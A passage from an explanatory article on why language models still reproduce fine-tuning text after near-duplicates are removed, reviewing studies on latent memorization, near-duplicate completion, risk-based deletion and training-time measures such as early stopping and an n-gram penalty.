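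Enron email was an exception for Pythia, since the sequences it had not memorized overlapped more with the rest of the data than the memorized ones did. The researchers attribute this to headers and disclaimers, whose short phrases recur throughout the collection. When they counted runs of 32 tokens instead, the memorized emails had more overlap. This result suggests that deleting longer repeated passages would reduce verbatim reuse in these newer models, but the comparison is observational, and other features of repeated text may also make it easier to memorize.

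## What is still reused after similar examples are removed

Even a perfect similarity filter would leave four sources of text reuse. A model can memorize text that occurs only once, and it can reproduce text from its pre-training. It can complete a deleted passage using partial matches still in the data. Deletion can also lead a model to memorize examples it otherwise would not have. Practitioners can limit some of this reuse by changing how the model is trained or by deleting the examples it is most likely to memorize, whether or not they resemble others.

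### Text that occurs only once

Deduplication keeps at least one copy of each text, and one copy is sometimes enough for a model to reuse it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied this in the pre-training of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. The developers of both models published the training data in its original order, along with many versions of the model saved during training. The researchers chose sequences that a model saw only once, early in training. They excluded text that a compression program could shrink by more than 20%, because repetitive text is easy to predict. They then gave each saved version the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its output into the real next 64 tokens.

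The models could not reproduce the vast majority of these sequences. For the few they had memorized, the average edit distance showed no clear trend as the models trained on other text, which was surprising because one might expect them to forget gradually. Some sequences disappeared from a model's output and came back thousands of training steps later, without the model training on them again. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization.

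To check whether the text was already stored, the researchers took sequences that were more than 50 edits away from the model's output at one point in training but came within 10 edits during the next 10,000 steps. They made 200 copies of the earlier model, each with slightly different random changes to its parameters, and looked at the output closest to the original text. This recovered many of these latent sequences, but not sequences that the model had never memorized or had not yet seen. Drawing 200 samples from the unchanged model at each of four temperatures did not reliably recover the latent sequences. A test that relies on a model's output can therefore miss text that the model has retained. The loss is more informative because it was much lower on latent sequences than on unmemorized ones.

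The models may have seen these sequences more than once. In their strictest check, the researchers counted two texts as repeats if they shared a run of at least 30 tokens, but Shilov and colleagues found that versions with much shorter shared runs also contribute to memorization. Two of the paper's examples, a bot's message in an Ubuntu chat channel and a blog's disclaimer about product claims, look like templates. Other versions of both probably occur elsewhere in the training data.

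Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, give a better idea of how much memorized text is rare. They examined everything that Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters had memorized from a deduplicated corpus, and sorted the sequences into three groups:

- **Recitation** covers sequences with at least six copies in the data.
- **Reconstruction** covers simple patterns that repeat or count upwards.
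- **Recollection** covers everything else, so these sequences have at most five copies.

Recitation made up the majority of memorized sequences at every model size, even though the corpus had been deduplicated. Recollection of rare text rose from 4.49% of memorized sequences in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. But much of the recollected prose came from legal and religious texts, which exist in many versions. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the models learned the small differences between versions, such as those between two translations of the same verse.

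Both studies concern pre-training, where a model usually sees a unique text once. Fine-tuning for several epochs makes memorization of such text more likely.

### Text from pre-training

Filtering the fine-tuning data does not remove what a model learned earlier. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning can lead models to reproduce passages of copyrighted books from their pre-training, even when no fine-tuning example contains those passages. The perplexity filter in the 2023 study of GPT-2 was meant to reduce this kind of reuse, although differences between training runs may explain part of its apparent success.

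Pre-training also affects how quickly a model memorizes the fine-tuning examples themselves. Borkar and colleagues measured the base model's loss on each sequence before fine-tuning. The base model could already nearly complete sequences with an average loss below 0.1 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of more than 90% for each correct token. These sequences made up between 1% and 27% of those memorized during fine-tuning, depending on the model and the dataset.

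Pythia's pre-training data is public, so the researchers could check why some sequences were already familiar to the model. They counted how often the eight-token runs in each sequence's ending occurred in that data. For general web text, the median total was about 40,800 for sequences with a very low starting loss and between 3 and 6 for the rest.

A model may memorize text this familiar after seeing it only once more. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on old books for one epoch, at least half of the memorized passages with a very low starting loss had endings that shared no eight-token run with the rest of the fine-tuning data. For those passages, a similarity filter would probably have had nothing to delete. But among a million passages, fewer than 100 were memorized and had such a low starting loss.

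### Passages completed from partial matches

Deleting every exact copy of a passage does not always stop a model from reproducing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by training models twice:

1. They pre-trained models similar to GPT-2, with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
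2. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and collected the passages for which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages.
3. They deleted these 50-token passages wherever they occurred in the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and gave it the same beginnings.

The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers picked a few of these at random and searched the original training data for similar text. Every one had near-duplicates, which the filter had missed because they were not exact copies. Many of the passages came from templates. For example, one genealogy website uses the same sentences for every surname, so deleting the page about one family leaves those sentences on the pages about other families.

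The researchers then tried stricter filters, which deleted any stretch of 50 tokens that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the completed passages. The strictest filter, which looked for shared runs of five tokens, reduced the share of passages the new models completed to about 1%, but it deleted 31% of the training data. Looking for runs of ten tokens deleted less than 2% of the data, but the models could then complete more of the passages.

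Most of what survived the strictest filter was text that a model can continue without having seen it, such as a list of Roman numerals. The researchers found no natural case in which a model put together a distinctive passage without the help of near-duplicates or an obvious pattern. With specially constructed training data, they got models to complete passages whose longer runs of text never appeared in that data. Larger models were generally better at this.

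The 40% figure probably overstates how much reuse would remain in a careful fine-tuning project. A web corpus contains far more near-duplicates than a few thousand examples do, and in a small dataset it is practical to compare every pair by edit distance, which would catch many of the texts that this filter missed. In another respect, the figure understates the remaining reuse, because Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of each passage, while deduplication keeps one.

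### Examples that deletion exposes

Deleting the examples that a model memorizes most easily can make other examples more vulnerable. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described this in image classifiers in 2022 and named it the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of vulnerable examples exposed another layer that had seemed safe. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. After some people's details were deleted, a model could memorize other people's details that it had not memorized before.

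A similarity filter could have this effect too, but it also has an opposite effect. Near-duplicates make one another easier to memorize, so deleting one should make the model less likely to memorize the others. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the remaining examples have in common with the deleted ones.

### Deleting the examples most likely to be memorized

Similarity is only one sign that a model will memorize an example. In November 2026, Borkar and colleagues proposed predicting memorization more directly and deleting the examples at greatest risk. Their method uses six features of each sequence, all of which a practitioner can compute before fine-tuning begins:

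| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Compressed size | How repetitive the text is |
| Perplexity | How well the base model already predicts the text |
| Variance of the loss | Whether some tokens are much harder to predict than others |
| Length of the gradient | How strongly the text would change the model's parameters |
| Drop in loss after one step | How much the model learns from a single training step on this text |
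| Relative drop in loss | The same drop as a share of the starting loss |

For the last two features, the program takes one training step on the sequence alone, measures the new loss and then restores the original model, so one sequence can't affect the measurements for another.

The researchers trained a classifier on the six features to predict which sequences a model had memorized in one trial run of fine-tuning. The classifier combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.999 across six datasets and three models. Compressed size alone was a poor predictor, with AUCs of 0.46 to 0.78, while the features based on the base model's loss and gradients were much better predictors.

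Practitioners may not need their own trial run, because the classifier also works on models and datasets it was not trained on. Its average AUC was 0.924 on a different model family, compared with 0.964 within the same family. It also transferred well between kinds of text, except that conversations were harder to predict.

#### The deletion test

To test the method, the researchers ranked a million sequences by predicted risk, deleted the top 1%, 5% or 10%, and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the rest for one epoch. The table shows the percentage of sequences that the model memorized.

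| Data | All data | Random 10% deleted | Top 1% deleted | Top 5% deleted | Top 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 3.55 | 2.90 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Old books | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| General web pages | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the riskiest 10% halved memorization of code, reduced it by 40% for conversations and almost eliminated it in the other three datasets. Random deletion had little effect on any dataset. Each result comes from a single run, except for code, where three runs gave almost identical rates.

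Deleting the top 10% had little effect on quality. It raised perplexity on new text of the same kind by at most 1.6% and changed accuracy on five general tests of language and reasoning by at most 1.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that the base model could already predict many of the deleted sequences well, so it had little to learn from them. However, the general tests are weak evidence of performance on specialised tasks, and a practitioner would still have to check whether the deleted examples contained facts that the model needs.

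The method also takes a lot of computation. Borkar and colleagues estimate that computing features took about 1,100 GPU hours, mostly for their largest models, compared with 370 for all the fine-tuning and testing. Ranking sequences by the base model's perplexity takes less computation and sometimes works nearly as well. With Pythia-1.4B, the lowest-perplexity 1% of book passages contained 96.4% of the memorized ones, compared with 97.9% for the classifier's top 1%. For mathematical web pages, however, the figures were 39.1% and 73.5%.

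#### Did deletion expose other examples?

The results allow a rough check for newly exposed examples. In a separate sample of code, the riskiest 10% of sequences contained 86% of the memorized ones. If the same were true in the deletion test and nothing else changed, deleting the riskiest 10% should have lowered memorization from 3.72% to about 0.6%, but it fell only to 1.87%.

One possible explanation is that the model memorized sequences it had not memorized before. Another is that the classifier found a smaller share of the memorized sequences in the dataset used for the deletion test. The researchers do not report which sequences the model memorized in each run.

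For conversations, memorization fell more than expected. The riskiest 10% contained only 37% of the memorized sequences, so deleting that 10% should have lowered the memorization rate from 4.87% to about 3.4%. The rate fell to 2.90%, so deletion may also have kept the model from memorizing some of the sequences that stayed in the data. This could happen if the deleted conversations shared templates with the remaining ones.

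#### Comparison with deduplication

Borkar and colleagues compared the full dataset, random deletion and deletion by predicted risk. They did not test deduplication on its own, so their results do not show whether a similarity filter would have done just as well. A similarity filter and deletion by predicted risk must remove some of the same examples, because memorized sequences often have duplicates and usually share more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than comparable unmemorized ones do.

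A further experiment suggests where deduplication would help most. The researchers trained one classifier on compressed size and the number of exact and near-duplicates, and another on the three features that come from gradients and single training steps. These are the AUCs for Qwen-2.5 1.5B:

| Data | Duplicates and compressed size | Gradients and single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 0.950 | 0.782 |
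| Enron email | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| Old books | 0.858 | 0.996 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Computer code | 0.824 | 0.968 |
| General web pages | 0.661 | 0.996 |

Duplicates are the better guide to what a model memorizes from conversations and email, and deduplication might have reduced memorization of conversations by more than the reported 40%. For general web pages, the number of duplicates helps little, and a similarity filter would probably miss much of what the model memorizes. A practitioner could use both deduplication and a similarity filter, but no published test appears to have combined them.

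The researchers counted only exact copying in the deletion test. In a separate analysis, the classifier also predicted near-exact copying well, with AUCs of 0.96 for code and 0.93 for conversations. They did not test whether it predicts paraphrase or idea reuse.

#### Larger models

Memorization in fine-tuning grows with model size. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data and found that the share of memorized sequences was roughly proportional to

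N^b

where N is the number of parameters and b depends on the data. Their estimates of b were 0.39 for conversations, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for general web pages. A model ten times as large would therefore memorize about 2.5, 2.7 and 6.8 times as many sequences, respectively. The estimates for conversations and code are imprecise because they rest on only five models. For code, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.72.

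The largest model memorized 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest one did, and many others. The extra sequences were harder to identify in advance. Among code sequences, the riskiest 10% contained 81.5% of those memorized by the smallest model but only 57.7% of those memorized by the largest. Practitioners with larger models would have to delete more data to get the same protection.

### Limiting memorization during training

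Another approach is to keep all the data and stop training before the model has memorized much of it. Slack and Al Moubayed had found that the usual stopping point often comes too late, so they looked for an earlier warning sign. After each epoch, they gave the model the beginning of each training example and compared its output with the example's next 20 tokens. Their score is the share of four-, five- and six-token runs in those 20 tokens that also appear anywhere in the output. There are 48 runs in 20 tokens, so a model that reproduces about ten of them scores 20%.

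One epoch before a model memorized an example, that example usually had a higher score than examples the model never memorized. The researchers found that it worked well to stop fine-tuning when the average score across the fine-tuning set passed 20%.

They also tried adding a penalty to the training loss, so that the model would become less confident about particular runs of tokens. For each run g, the penalty is

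λ · [max(0, p(g) − p₀(g) − τ)]²

where p is the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to the run, p₀ is the probability that the original model gives to it, τ is a margin within which there is no penalty, and λ sets the strength. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and fine-tuning raises the probability of a run from 0.05 to 0.60. The excess is then 0.45, and the penalty is about 0.2λ. If the original probability was already 0.55, the increase is within the margin and there is no penalty. The method requires the original model to run alongside the new one throughout training.

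The researchers compared both methods with goldfish loss, an existing technique that leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. The model is not directly trained to predict those tokens, so it is more likely to depart from the original text when it reaches them. The table shows average results for six models with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on question answering, summarisation and instruction following. The last column shows how far performance fell below the best result of ordinary fine-tuning.

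| Method | Examples memorized | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.4% | – |
| Stopping on the n-gram score | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| N-gram penalty | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Early stopping cut memorization by more than half, and the penalty cut it by 70%. Slack and Al Moubayed say the penalty reduced memorization by about 40% compared with early stopping, but their own averages give 34%. Early stopping was the simplest method but reduced performance the most. Large models still memorized some examples with the penalty. Llama3 70B memorized 7.4% of them, down from 25.7%.

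These percentages are not directly comparable with those for deletion by predicted risk. Slack and Al Moubayed trained for up to eight epochs and required only 20 tokens of exact text, while Borkar and colleagues trained for one epoch and required 50. The performance figures also measure different things, since Slack and Al Moubayed tested the models on the tasks they were fine-tuned for.

Deduplication is still necessary even if the training method changes. Ken Liu and colleagues point out that goldfish loss can fail when the data contains several versions of a text, because a token skipped in one version may count towards the loss in another. Deleting near-duplicates first would reduce this problem.

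### Which measures address which sources

No study has tested all these measures against all four sources, so most of the entries below are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Text that occurs once | Text from pre-training | Partial matches | Newly exposed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting similar examples | No | No | Partly, if the filter tolerates edits | No, and may create some |
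| Deleting by predicted memorization | Yes, if the classifier flags it | Only where it also occurs in the fine-tuning data | Partly | No, and may create some |
| Stopping on the n-gram score | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| N-gram penalty | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |

Early stopping and the penalty apply to every example, including those without duplicates. Because they delete nothing, they cannot expose new examples as deletion can. After a practitioner deletes some examples, both measures still apply to any others that the model begins to memorize. They should also work against partial matches because they use runs of only a few tokens, which edited copies of a passage often share.

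Reuse of text from pre-training is the hardest to prevent. The n-gram score covers only the fine-tuning examples, so it would not rise if the model began to reproduce a book from its pre-training. Stopping fine-tuning earlier might still help by changing the model less, but Slack and Al Moubayed did not measure this. The penalty compares the model with its original version, so it does not discourage text that the original already predicted with confidence. Deletion by predicted risk can remove a fine-tuning example that also occurred in pre-training, but the model may still reproduce the text from pre-training.
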